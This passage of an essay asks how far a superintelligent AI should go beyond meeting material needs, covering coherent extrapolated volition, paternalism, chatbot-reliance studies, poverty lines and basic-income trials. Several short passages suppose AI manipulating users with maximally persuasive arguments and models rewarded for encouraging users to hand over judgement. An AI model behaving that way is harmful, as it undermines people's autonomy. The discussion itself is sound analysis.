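A bolder proposal is to go beyond what people say they want. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but Yudkowsky calls box B his volition, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

Yudkowsky would give an AI a procedure, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), rather than his own vision of the future. The AI would extend Fred's case to everyone by working out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. A simple majority would not count as agreement, since a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also measures how far the AI has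 extrapolated. Fred would agree with a short-distance extrapolation as soon as someone explained it, but at a long distance he would find his own supposed wishes incomprehensible.

CEV takes a lot into account, but the AI might end up doing little. It might only set the simple background rules that Yudkowsky favours, and if people's extrapolated wishes were to have no such AI, it would replace itself or shut down.

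His essay also warns about short lists of purposes. Human beings have hundreds of drives, so programmers who gave an AI only ten moral principles would leave it indifferent to everything else. In the story "With Folded Hands", for example, robots protect people from harm and distress but care nothing for their liberty. An AI that valued only feeding people might chain farmers to their fields. Even an AI with a short mandate therefore needs to respect many values that the mandate does not mention.

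The most obvious objection to CEV is that nobody knows how to do it. Yudkowsky and others agree, in a later LessWrong page, that it is far too hard for a first superintelligence. They recommend giving the first one a relatively simple, limited task and leaving CEV to the second. Under this plan, the limited mandate is a temporary safety measure, and the broad aim remains.

People's wishes might also fail to converge. The LessWrong page says the AI should leave alone the matters on which people disagree. If they agreed on nothing, it could at least give starving people pizza with a topping they like, a fallback close to meeting basic needs. Most people might also still want something terrible after all that reflection, such as the right to own artificial people as slaves. The page therefore adds a check by the project's contributors, a second attempt that leaves out those who would act without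 caring about others, and the option of not running the result.

Yudkowsky does not think people should treat one another this way. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky writes, "that settles it", because humans extrapolate poorly and are too fond of interfering for someone's own good. He applies different precautions to an AI. But a real system would be trained on human writing by a company with products to sell, and its builders would have to demonstrate that it was free of those two faults.

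### A comfortable future may fall far short

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that preventing disaster may add less value than making a good future much better. MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, uses illustrative numbers close to his own views. In his example, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century without a catastrophe that destroys nearly all future value, and if it survives, the future will be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Making survival certain would raise the expected value of the future from 8% to 10% of the best feasible, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the surviving futures as good as the best feasible one would raise it from 8% to 80%, a gain 36 times as large.

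The result depends heavily on how good the future would be by default. The first row below is MacAskill's, and the other two apply the same arithmetic to more optimistic assumptions.

| Chance of survival | Value of the future if we survive | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 80% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| 80% | 90% | 18% | 8% | 0.4 |

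The case for letting AI do more therefore depends on whether a world without poverty and other obvious evils is already close to the best possible. MacAskill doubts that it is. A "common-sense utopia", a society like ours with its worst flaws removed and plenty of what we now want, might be only slightly better than today's world compared with what is possible. Meeting material needs would get us at most part of the way to that utopia.

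MacAskill thinks the strongest objection is that nobody may know how to improve the distant future. He also thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures look like, and that it would be a great mistake to commit to one vision today. His immediate goal is "viatopia", a state in which the risk of extinction is very low, many moral views can flourish and society makes its major decisions thoughtfully. Limiting AI to material needs could suit this goal, because it would keep people fed while they decide. But MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse don't expect people to find the best futures by default, so he wants advanced AI to have good, reflective values as well as being corrigible (willing to accept human correction). On this view, a great deal would be wasted if AI could help people think better but didn't.

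### When may anyone steer people for their own good?

John Stuart Mill's classic answer, in *On Liberty* (1859), is that society may use force against a competent adult to prevent harm to others, but not solely for that person's own good. Others may still argue, persuade and plead. Mill allowed one apparent exception. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. The man's case is very like Fred's. If the bridge is only risky, though, the bystander should warn him and let him choose.

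In his 1972 essay "Paternalism", Gerald Dworkin argued that rational people would agree in advance to some interference as insurance against their own weakness, much as Odysseus ordered his crew to tie him to the mast. Dworkin required anyone who interferes to meet a heavy burden of proof and to choose the option that restricts liberty least. An AI that guides a user with their consent is doing something similar, but the user has actually agreed to the guidance, whereas under Dworkin's test someone else may have to judge what a rational person would have agreed to.

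Joseph Raz went further from Mill in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), arguing that governments may promote valuable ways of life because autonomy requires good options as well as the absence of force. In one of his examples, a man has fallen into a pit with enough food to keep him alive for life. Nobody coerces him, but he can decide only when to eat and whether to scratch his ear, so Raz concluded that he is not autonomous. The example is a serious problem for the view that food and non-interference are enough. However, Raz also held that coercion and manipulation violate autonomy, so his view would let an AI build a library or fund a choir more readily than pressure anyone to take part.

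Mill's permission to persuade also seems riskier when the persuader is a superintelligence. He had in mind friends and neighbours, whose arguments a person can usually resist. An AI that could find the one sentence most likely to change someone's mind would not need force, so Mill's rule against force would protect people very little.

### Help only on request

As a compromise, the AI could provide material goods to everyone and other help only to those who ask. It would answer the widower if he called but would never call him. This meets Mill's objection and much of the complaint about withholding help that people want.

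But some of the people who most need help don't ask for it. Severe depression can make asking feel pointless, and a violent husband may read his wife's messages. The AI could reach some of them by telling everyone what help exists, as doctors do with posters in their waiting rooms, and then waiting to be asked.

Requests can also affect people who did not make them. A man may ask how to win back his wife, who has not asked for anything, or ten million voters may ask the AI to remove a president without the other side's consent. Helping on request therefore works reasonably well for advice and company, but hardly at all for fixing bad government.

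A person's request for an AI's help may count as consent even if she depends on the AI. A patient depends on a surgeon who knows far more than she does, yet her consent counts if she broadly understands the operation and can refuse it without losing the rest of her care. By this standard, relying on an AI for food does not invalidate a person's consent to its advice unless she has reason to fear that ignoring the advice might affect her food. The two services would therefore have to be visibly separate.

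Influence is harder to remove than fear. An AI that has talked to someone since childhood will have shaped what she thinks is worth asking for. Parents and schools do that too, and we still treat adults as able to consent. I think her request for the AI to do more stops being a good reason to do it when the AI created the need, for example by hinting for months that her friends don't understand her. The request is a better reason if she would still make it after learning how she came to want it and spending some time away from the AI. Few users of today's chatbots have had their requests tested in either way.

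### Evidence from today's chatbots

Today's chatbots already give non-material help to a very large number of people who ask for it. Gallup and the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab surveyed people aged 15 to 22 online in 16 countries. The sample was more than 16,000 according to Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), and 15,925 according to Век's *Исследование* (2026). About 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Most who rated an AI companion gave it a middling score, though nearly half of the Australians with AI friends called the relationship high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

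The young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but this is only a correlation. The researchers warned that lonely people may turn to AI, AI may affect their social lives, or something else may explain both the loneliness and the AI use. Another correlation in Gault shows what a chatbot may be unable to replace. Young people with none of the kinds of friendship in the survey were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family, even after the researchers allowed for country, age, gender and relationships with parents.

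Random assignment can separate these explanations. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The longer break reduced loneliness more than the shorter one, by an estimated 0.10 (p = 0.03, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if the break had no effect). Two weeks after people went back to AI, the estimated reduction was 0.16. The fourteen-day group also met more people in person and spent more time socialising during the break.

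Most participants had not been using ChatGPT for company, and about 84% said they used it most often for productivity. Their written answers suggest that without AI they asked other people for help with tasks, which led to more contact. The result is good evidence of a causal effect for these users over a month, although they knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. It also poses a difficulty for both sides of the argument. Practical help alone seems to have reduced human contact, so people's friendships might change even if AI is kept out of them.

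Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, tested conversation more directly. They randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics, for four weeks. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialised less with other people. But participants chose how long to use it, so this finding is again a correlation inside a randomised trial. Since everyone had a chatbot, the trial also could not show whether having one is better than having none.

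The best evidence on AI advice is a trial by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. Some of its 2,302 UK participants spent twenty minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. About 75% of them later reported following its advice, but after two to three weeks their wellbeing was no better than that of a control group who had chatted with the model about hobbies. The trial shows that people may readily follow an AI's advice even when it brings them no lasting benefit, though short conversations with a 2024 model are weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do.

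*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that people were handing over their judgement. It looked for exchanges that could distort users' view of reality, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. In some, Claude wrote an entire message to a partner and the user seemed to send it unchanged. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but the rate was higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Users also tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly. The study had no control group and mostly could not follow people's lives afterwards, so it measures the potential for harm rather than how often harm occurred.

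### What the companies ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish model specs, and neither company limits its models to practical matters. In its constitution for Claude, issued in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to care about users' long-term wellbeing while respecting their right to make decisions about their own lives. If a legal activity would endanger only the user, Claude should generally lean towards the user's autonomy, which is close to Mill's position. Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it and also help the person find other sources.

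OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions from the company, developers and users to settle conflicts between them. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section telling its models not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, and to support people's ties to the wider world. In a December update, quoted by Laukkonen and colleagues, OpenAI told the models to "love humanity, be curious, be warm".

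Both companies' written instructions to their models describe something like positive alignment, with help on nearly any subject and some care for the user's independence. A model may not follow these instructions in every conversation. And if people prefer the conversations in which they hand over their judgement, as Sharma and colleagues found, a company that trains its models on user approval will reward behaviour it has instructed them to avoid.

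## Can material needs be separated from everything else?

An AI limited to meeting basic needs must have a list of what to provide. Some items are easy to list because everyone needs them, such as clean water, enough calories and protection from measles. But economists and philosophers have spent fifty years trying to list what a decent life requires, and their lists usually include more than material goods.

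### Lists of needs

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, made the best-known early attempt to define basic needs in *Employment, Growth and Basic Needs* (1976). Economic growth in many poor countries had done little for their poorest people, so the ILO wanted governments to aim directly at a minimum standard of living. This minimum covered what families consume at home, such as food, shelter, clothing and some furniture, and services for whole communities, such as drinking water, sanitation, transport, health care and schools. The ILO also wanted people to take part in the decisions that affected them, which is a political demand.

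The economist Paul Streeten, who developed the basic needs approach at the World Bank, treated goods as a means to a full life. In "Basic Needs: Some Unsettled Questions" (1984), he still asked who should decide what the needs are, and whether "basic needs" meant a bundle of goods or the conditions for a long and healthy life.

Even food can meet a person's material needs without fitting the way they live. In 1945 the economist George Stigler worked out the cheapest diet that would meet a man's nutritional requirements at 1939 American prices. It cost about $40 a year and consisted of wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried beans. Stigler did not recommend it to anyone. Official poverty lines avoid this result by taking account of what people actually eat. Poor countries typically start with the cost of those foods, then add an estimate for everything else, according to the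 World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025).

Amartya Sen raised a deeper objection in his 1979 lecture "Equality of What?", arguing that people benefit to different degrees from the same goods. A woman who uses a wheelchair, for example, may need a larger income than her neighbour to get to the shops. Sen therefore focused on capability, the range of things a person is actually able to do or be, such as being well nourished or taking part in community life. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but the person fasting is able to eat more.

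If Sen is right, an AI that gave everyone the same goods would leave some people's needs unmet. To do better, it would have to know a lot about each person's body, home and family, which is a problem for a system meant to leave private life alone.

Sen declined to fix a list of capabilities. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote one in *Women and Human Development* (2000) and argued that governments must bring everyone up to a threshold on all ten items. Her list includes life and bodily health, but also emotions, play, ties to other people and political participation. In her view, a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of another, so someone with plenty of food but no friends would still fall below the threshold.

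In *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), Len Doyal and Ian Gough asked what people in any culture must have to avoid serious harm, by which they meant being unable to take part in social life. They answered that people need physical health and autonomy, and that autonomy depends on mental health, understanding and real opportunities to act. Food and housing serve these two needs, and so do education, security in childhood and close relationships. On this theory, an AI that kept everyone physically healthy and housed could still leave their need for autonomy largely unmet.

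A supporter of the limited mandate can accept all of these theories of what people need, because no single provider has to meet every need. The AI could meet material needs while families, schools and parliaments looked after the rest. That is a good reply, provided that the AI's work doesn't weaken those institutions.

### Why needs grow with wealth

Even the plainly material part of the list keeps changing. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith observed that the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen, but that by his time a respectable day labourer in most of Europe would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Custom had made leather shoes a necessity for both sexes in England, for men only in Scotland, and for neither in France. Sen later used the shirt to argue that people everywhere need to be able to appear in public without shame, but that the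 goods this requires depend on what everyone else has.

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch argued that some goods are positional, meaning that their value to one person depends on how many others have them. A degree helps less in getting a job once every applicant has one, and only so many houses fit on the quietest street in town, however many robots there are to build them. An AI could permanently end food shortages, but people would still compete for positional goods, perhaps harder than before.

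Richer countries tend to set higher poverty lines. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) gives the line as $1.48 a day in the Democratic Republic of Congo, $32.45 in the United Kingdom and $43.16 in Norway, after adjusting for differences in prices. Martin Ravallion and Shaohua Chen, in "Weakly Relative Poverty" (2011), found that the lines of the poorest countries hardly varied with average consumption. Once average consumption passed roughly $2 a day, the lines rose by about a dollar for every three dollars of extra consumption. This suggests that there is a physical minimum, but that most countries set their poverty lines above it.

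A poverty line can rise even when needs have not grown. In 2025, the World Bank raised its extreme poverty line from $2.15 to $3.00 a day, largely because it had better measurements of what basic needs cost in the poorest countries.

The World Bank also publishes a societal poverty line, which moves with a country's own standard of living. The World Bank's formula, in 2017 prices per person per day, is:

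societal poverty line = the larger of $2.15 and ($1.15 + half the median income)

The median is the income of the person in the middle, with half the country above and half below. Where it is $10 a day, the line is $1.15 + $5.00 = $6.15. If the median triples to $30, the line becomes $1.15 + $15.00 = $16.15. (The World Bank has since moved to 2021 prices, so its current dollar amounts differ.)

Now suppose that an AI triples everyone's income. A woman who had $5 a day has $15. She can buy three times as much as before but is still poor, because the line has risen from $6.15 to $16.15. Only those who started between about $5.38 and $6.15 escape poverty. If the line had stayed at $6.15, everyone who started above $2.05 would have escaped. If the AI's mandate is to keep everybody out of societal poverty, raising incomes has also raised the amount it must guarantee, from $6.15 a day to $16.15.

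Even if the poverty line moves with the median income, the AI could meet it by raising the lowest incomes closer to the median. But its mandate would then include how a country distributes income, which people contest in elections.

A fixed line set high enough might avoid the problem. *Raising the Bar* (2025) argues for a single upper line that treats everyone equally, wherever they were born. Poverty statistics give no weight to gains above the line, so it should be set where further gains matter little. GlobalDev puts that point at $21.50 a day or more in 2017 prices, ten times the old line for extreme poverty. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that extra income does little for wellbeing once people's needs are met, and that AI should serve an economy whose goal is "enough for all" within environmental limits.

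A fixed poverty line would at least give an AI a stopping point, but the same sum buys different standards of living in different places, even within Europe. In The India Forum's *Oops! ... The World Bank Did it Again*, Moatsos compares a common European line of $21.82 a day with lines based on what a basic living standard costs in each country, and finds that the two methods give starkly different poverty rates. In Norway, $21.50 would be little more than half the national poverty line. A Norwegian living on it would not starve, but would have trouble affording what people there need to appear in public without shame, as Adam Smith said of the linen shirt in his day.

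Depending on the poverty line chosen, a mandate to end poverty could also mean helping anywhere from one person in ten to four in five. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) counts 811 million people living on less than $3.00 a day and 3.7 billion on less than $8.30. At about $30 a day, a typical line in rich countries, Our World in Data would count about 80% of the world as poor.

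### Hard cases

Medical care appears on almost every list of material needs, and it accounts for much of the difficulty in separating them from other needs. Depression is an illness, and antidepressants are as material as insulin. But for milder depression, the 2022 guideline from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises doctors not to routinely start with drugs. It suggests options such as group exercise, or therapy that helps patients return to activities they have been avoiding. An AI that treated depression well would therefore talk to patients about how they spend their week and whom they see. Forbidding those conversations would make its care worse than a good clinic's today. A mandate limited to material needs could allow them when a patient asks for treatment, but it would then cover relationships and purpose too, at least for anyone with a diagnosis.

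Fertility treatment raises the question of who counts as a patient. The World Health Organization classes infertility as a disease, but a single woman or a lesbian couple may want treatment even though nothing is medically wrong. If a health system paid only for infertile people, it would favour one kind of family. Paying for everyone would endorse a view about who should be able to have children, and if the system paid for nobody, only people with savings could get treatment.

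An AI limited to meeting material needs could end up extending human lifespans without anyone deciding that it should. Curing heart disease, cancer or dementia is plainly medical care. If an AI cured them all, people might live to 130, with large effects on inheritance, marriage and lifetime judicial appointments. Cost limits this today, but an AI capable of running the world's hospitals would presumably lower it.

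In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe claims to technology based on essential goods as "capped", because they run out once people's basic needs are met. But they also say that what people can reasonably claim depends on the technology of their age, so no mother could claim a right to obstetric forceps, their opening example, before anyone had invented them. One London family of barber-surgeons kept forceps secret for more than three generations. Within a decade of a public demonstration in 1723, they were part of standard practice.

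The mandate could try to separate school buildings from lessons, with the AI building and heating the school and the school board writing the curriculum. That would leave questions that a builder can't answer, such as which language the teachers use and how long children must stay in school. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade because further schooling threatened their religious way of life. But leaving schools off the mandate's list would be hard to justify when even the World Bank (2026) counts education and basic infrastructure alongside money in its broader measure of poverty.

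Internet access is arguably a necessity now, as a linen shirt was in Adam Smith's time, because many people need it to apply for a job or see a doctor. It also carries most of a country's news and political argument. Whoever runs the network has to decide what to do about fraud, threats and banned material, so an AI that supplied the connection would need to set a policy on speech or have someone else set one.

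Providing housing also means deciding who lives where. An AI could house everyone cheaply by building on empty land, but a widow may want to stay near her daughter, in a district where thousands of others also want to live. Somebody has to allocate the homes there by price, waiting list or lottery, and each method favours different people.

Care of the old combines most of these difficulties. A machine can wash and feed a man of ninety, but he may mainly want someone who remembers his wife. His children might also stop visiting once the machine arrives, though the evidence from human services is more encouraging. Brandt, Haberkern and Szydlik (2009), in "Intergenerational Help and Care in Europe", found that where public services were more extensive, more adult children gave their parents practical help, while fewer did the heavy physical care. However, the study compared countries that differ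 in many ways, and no country has yet had care machines that also provide good company.

### Provision changes how people live

Even if everyone agreed on a list of material needs, the way an AI met them would still affect families and culture. Some of the best evidence comes from a housing lottery in the Indian city of Ahmedabad, which offered winners from the slums better homes on the edge of the city. "Moving to Opportunity or Isolation?" (Barnhardt, Field and Pande, 2017) compared winners and losers fourteen years later. The winners had better housing, but their incomes and children's outcomes were no better. They were more isolated from relatives and their caste networks, and had fewer people to turn to in an emergency. About a third had never moved in, and another third had moved in and left.

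Because a lottery chose who got the housing, the move itself probably caused the winners' isolation. A planner who measured only housing and running water would have missed this and judged the scheme a success. The result applies only partly to an AI provider, which could build in better places and replace the emergency loans that neighbours used to provide, but could not so easily replace the neighbours themselves.

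It also matters who in the household receives the help. In the late 1970s, Britain replaced a tax allowance for children, which had mostly raised fathers' take-home pay, with a cash benefit paid to mothers. "Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?" (Lundberg, Pollak and Wales, 1997) found that families then spent more on women's and children's clothes relative to men's. An AI that sends one food account to each household must name an account holder, which gives that person a little more power at home. Separate accounts for each adult would make it easier to leave a bad marriage, which many people would welcome but some religious communities would not.

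The largest side effect of having AI meet material needs would be on work. Farming alone employs about a quarter of the world's workers, and few of them could sell grain if machines gave it away. Donated clothes offer a small precedent. Garth Frazer (2008), in "Used-Clothing Donations and Apparel Production in Africa", estimated that imports of used clothing explained about 40% of the fall in African clothing production between 1981 and 2000, and about half of the fall in jobs. The estimate rests on comparisons between countries, so it is less certain than the result of a randomized experiment, but it is plausible that local tailors lost customers when people could buy cheap imported shirts.

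The World Bank points out that nearly all poor households have only one productive asset, their ability to work. An AI that fed them while making their labour worthless would give them more goods but leave them with nothing to bargain with. A tax-funded income of the kind Amodei proposes, which O'Neill and colleagues also favour if AI replaces most labour, would replace the lost wages but not the other things people get from a job. An AI could leave some of the work to people, but it would then have to make a cultural decision about which jobs were worth keeping.

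### Three ways to settle the list

One solution is to give people an income and let them choose how to spend it. A family could spend it on a better flat, a wedding or piano lessons, and the AI would not have to judge any of these choices. This removes much of the paternalism, but someone must still decide how much to pay, which again raises the question of where to set the poverty line. It also doesn't answer Sen's objection, because if two people each receive $20 a day and one must spend $8 of it on getting around in a wheelchair, their equal incomes do not leave them equally well off. Money also cannot buy care at a clinic that nobody has built, and when everyone's income rises together, much of the increase may go into bidding up rents in the same desirable areas.

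Communities could define the list themselves. For Britain's Minimum Income Standard, researchers at Loughborough University ask groups of ordinary people what a household needs. The groups include what it takes to participate in society, such as a week's holiday in the UK. In 2008 they thought home internet essential only for households with children at secondary school, but by 2010 they thought it essential for all working-age households. As with Smith's linen shirt, what counts as a necessity depends on custom, but here the people affected decide what to include.

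The method works less well when members of a community disagree about more serious matters than holidays. A majority could leave contraception off the list, or decide that girls need less schooling than boys. People who have had very little for a long time may also ask for very little, as Sen and Nussbaum warned. If an AI pays from a common fund, each community has a reason to ask for more than its neighbours.

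The remaining option is to set the list of material needs by law, so that everyone knows what the AI owes them and where its authority ends. South Africa's constitution does something similar by giving everyone a right of access to housing, health care, food and water, within the state's available resources. In *Soobramoney* (1997), the Constitutional Court held that a hospital could refuse long-term dialysis to a man with kidney failure because the hospital did not have enough machines. In *Mazibuko* (2009), the Court declined to say how much free water people were owed, after one lower court had set the amount at 50 litres per person per day and another at 42. It upheld Johannesburg's policy of giving each household 6,000 free litres a month, whatever its size.

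A constitutional right to water did not specify an amount, and judges could leave that decision to elected officials partly because money was short. An AI with vast resources would have a much weaker excuse for refusing dialysis, or whatever treatment came after it. A fixed list of material needs also becomes outdated. A careful drafter in 1976 would have left out the internet, and each amendment is an opportunity to widen the AI's mandate.

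Combining the three would probably work better than relying on any one. The law could guarantee the things that vary least, such as water, basic food, vaccines and emergency medicine. An income could cover most of the rest, with supplements for disability, and local people could decide about schools, building sites and care homes. The AI would then have few contested choices to make. But somebody would still have to set the income each year, and so decide how much of the AI's new wealth should go to the people with the least.

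## What happens to people who receive a guaranteed income?

A guaranteed income lets people decide for themselves what they need, and researchers have tested this form of basic provision on many thousands of people. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, founded OpenResearch, the non-profit lab behind one of the most generous US trials (The 19th, 2024). In the blog post that proposed the study, he wrote that technology might eliminate traditional jobs and make a basic income necessary, according to CBS News.

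### $1,000 a month in Texas and Illinois

The participants were 21 to 40 years old. Their households had an average income of about $29,900 a year, so $1,000 a month raised it by 40%. They had answered an invitation to a programme paying "$50 or more" a month. Everyone received $50 a month at first, and then a lottery raised the payment to $1,000 for a third of them, from November 2020 to October 2023. The organisers left out people in public housing or on federal disability benefits because they might have lost that help, so the study provides little evidence about people who cannot work.

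*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found large but short-lived improvements in stress and food security. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) found a similar pattern in happiness, measured by life satisfaction and the balance of good and bad feelings. Recipients scored higher than the control group in the first year but not clearly higher in the second. By the end they scored slightly lower, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

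Vivalt and colleagues compare this to the "hedonic treadmill", people's tendency to get used to better circumstances. The first year was also the worst of the pandemic, when an extra $1,000 may have relieved more worry than it did later. Either way, researchers who stopped after a year would have reported a success.

Recipients used more medical care but did not become healthier. Miller and colleagues reported that recipients went to hospitals, emergency departments and dentists more often, and spent about $20 a month more on care. Neither recipients' own accounts nor clinical tests showed better physical health, and their mental health was no better after the first year. On many of these measures, the data ruled out even small gains. OpenResearch did find that drinking that interfered with recipients' responsibilities fell by 20%, and argues that the extra care may improve their health in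 the long run.

Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group, and the share with a job was 4.1 percentage points lower. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. For each dollar a household received, it earned about 28 cents less. The trial began in the first year of the pandemic, and both groups were working more by the time of these results, so without a control group the cash would have seemed to increase work.

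Recipients took longer to find work, with the average spell without a job lasting 8.6 months instead of 7.8. Vivalt and colleagues found no overall improvement in the jobs recipients held, though supporters of basic income have long hoped that people would use the security to hold out for better ones. They compared jobs on 35 measures, including pay, stability and daily working life, and could rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. More recipients had an idea for a business, but the number who started one did not clearly rise.

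Participants also kept time diaries on a phone app, which showed that recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure. The diaries ruled out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement, and recipients spent about as much time with other people as the control group did. Vivalt and colleagues do not regard the extra leisure as a waste, because giving up wages for it suggests that people valued it highly. Recipients also came to see work as more important, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*.

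The evidence on people's sense of control is weaker. In OpenResearch's *Dream bigger. Do more. Consider more* (2024), recipients were 5% more likely than the control group to have a budget, and by the end they were 6 percentage points more likely to plan further education. One recipient, Kendra, felt "more in control of my destiny". But Vivalt and colleagues found no significant effect on the number of people who completed a degree.

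### Two years in Finland

In 2017 and 2018, Finland's government ran a narrower test of whether unemployed people would work more if they could keep their benefit after finding a job. The social insurance agency, Kela, randomly chose 2,000 people aged 25 to 58 who were receiving basic unemployment benefit, and paid them €560 a month for two years with no duty to look for work. Participation was compulsory. The other people on that benefit formed the control group.

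The payment was about the same size as the benefit it replaced, so people who stayed unemployed were hardly any richer. The trial therefore tested the effect of removing conditions more than the effect of extra money. "Removing Welfare Traps" (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2022) found no significant change in days worked during the first year, even though taking a job had become much more profitable. In the second year, recipients worked about six days more than the control group. But the government had tightened the benefit rules that January, and the gain is hard to interpret because the new rules affected the two groups differently.

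In a survey near the end of Finland's basic income experiment, recipients rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in the control group. This result is encouraging but weak, because only 31% of recipients and 20% of the control group responded, and Kela, the agency running the experiment, had not surveyed anyone before the payments began.

### Three years in Germany

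Germany's Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen (basic income pilot project) provides much better evidence that money can lastingly improve how people in a rich country feel. More than two million people applied, and the charity Mein Grundeinkommen paid 107 of them €1,200 a month, tax-free, for three years from mid-2021. A control group of 1,580 similar people received only small fees for answering surveys. All participants were aged 21 to 40, lived alone at the start and had a net income of between €1,100 and €2,600 a month.

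*Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) combined answers on mental health, purpose and life satisfaction into one index. During the payments, recipients scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than the control group, enough to move someone from the middle of that group to about its 65th percentile. Their sense of purpose rose by 0.25 standard deviations and their autonomy by 0.32.

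Eighteen months after the last payment, the effect on the index was still 0.36. The effect on satisfaction with income, however, fell by about half during the programme, from 0.68 to 0.35, and was no longer statistically significant once the payments had stopped. Recipients seem to have got used to the money but kept benefiting from how they had used it. They saved more than a third of it and gave 7% to 8% to charities, friends and family. They also spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends, and there are some signs that they slept longer.

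Recipients were as likely to have a job as the control group. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) used employers' reports to the social security system to rule out an effect on employment of more than 5 percentage points in either direction. Self-reported working hours fell by about 1.3 a week, the same as in the US trial.

These results call for caution because the paid group was small, everyone knew who was being paid, and the charity campaigns for a basic income. Recipients might have exaggerated their happiness to help the cause, or the control group might have been disappointed. Bohmann and colleagues reply that recipients were no more likely than the control group to favour a basic income afterwards, and that what people reported about their work matched official records. Those are good checks, but they concern opinions and jobs rather than happiness.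 The researchers had also planned to check stress physically, by measuring the hormone cortisol in hair, but too few people gave samples.

The difference between the German and US results is still puzzling, because the payments were similar. The German payment was larger relative to income, raising household incomes by 46% to 110%, compared with 40% in the United States. Economists often assume that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so that equal percentage gains count equally. On that assumption, the effect should have been proportional to ln(1.40), or 0.34, in the United States and to between ln(1.46) and ln(2.10), or 0.38 to 0.74, in Germany, making the German effect at most about twice as large. But the US data ruled out a lasting gain in mental health of more than 0.028 standard deviations, which is less than a tenth of the German gain.

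Bohmann and colleagues think the German and American results differed mainly because of who controlled the money. The Germans could spend it as they liked, while the Americans lived in households averaging three people and often had to use it for shared needs. The Germans also had nearly universal health insurance, and 94% of them were working at the start, compared with 58% of the Americans. One way to test the explanation would be to check whether Americans who lived alone benefited more than the rest. If control does matter most, that would favour an AI provider paying each adult separately. It would also mean that a guaranteed income helps most when people's other basic needs are already secure.

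### Payments to new mothers

Baby's First Years is a US trial of whether money changes how young children develop. In 2018 and 2019, researchers recruited 1,000 mothers with incomes below the poverty line from maternity wards in New York, New Orleans, Omaha and Minneapolis–St Paul. A lottery assigned 400 of them to receive $333 a month and the other 600 to receive $20. The researchers promised the payments for 40 months and later extended them to 76. The larger payment raised family income by about 18%, and the last one went out in September 2025, according to *Effects of a randomized controlled trial of unconditional cash transfers*.

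Mothers who received monthly cash payments from their child's birth used them much as supporters had hoped. *Effects of a monthly unconditional cash transfer starting at birth* (Gennetian, Duncan and colleagues, 2024) found that in the first three years they spent more money on things for their children and more time on early learning, such as reading. But the payments did not reduce hardship or stress, or improve mothers' mental health. *The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children's Development* (Noble, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) found no significant effect on the children at about age four in any of the seven outcomes chosen in advance, which included vocabulary, self-control, behaviour and brain activity.

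An American Enterprise Institute article cites the result as evidence against using unrestricted cash to help children. Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, objects in *The New York Times Missed the Real Story on UBI and Kids* that the payment was modest and that other cash programmes have had good long-run results. The best-known example comes from North Carolina, where the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians began sharing casino profits with all its members in 1996. "Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes" (Akee et al., 2010) found that an extra $4,000 a year gave children in the poorest households about one more year of schooling by age 21. The study compared Cherokee families with their neighbours instead of using a lottery, so the finding is less secure.

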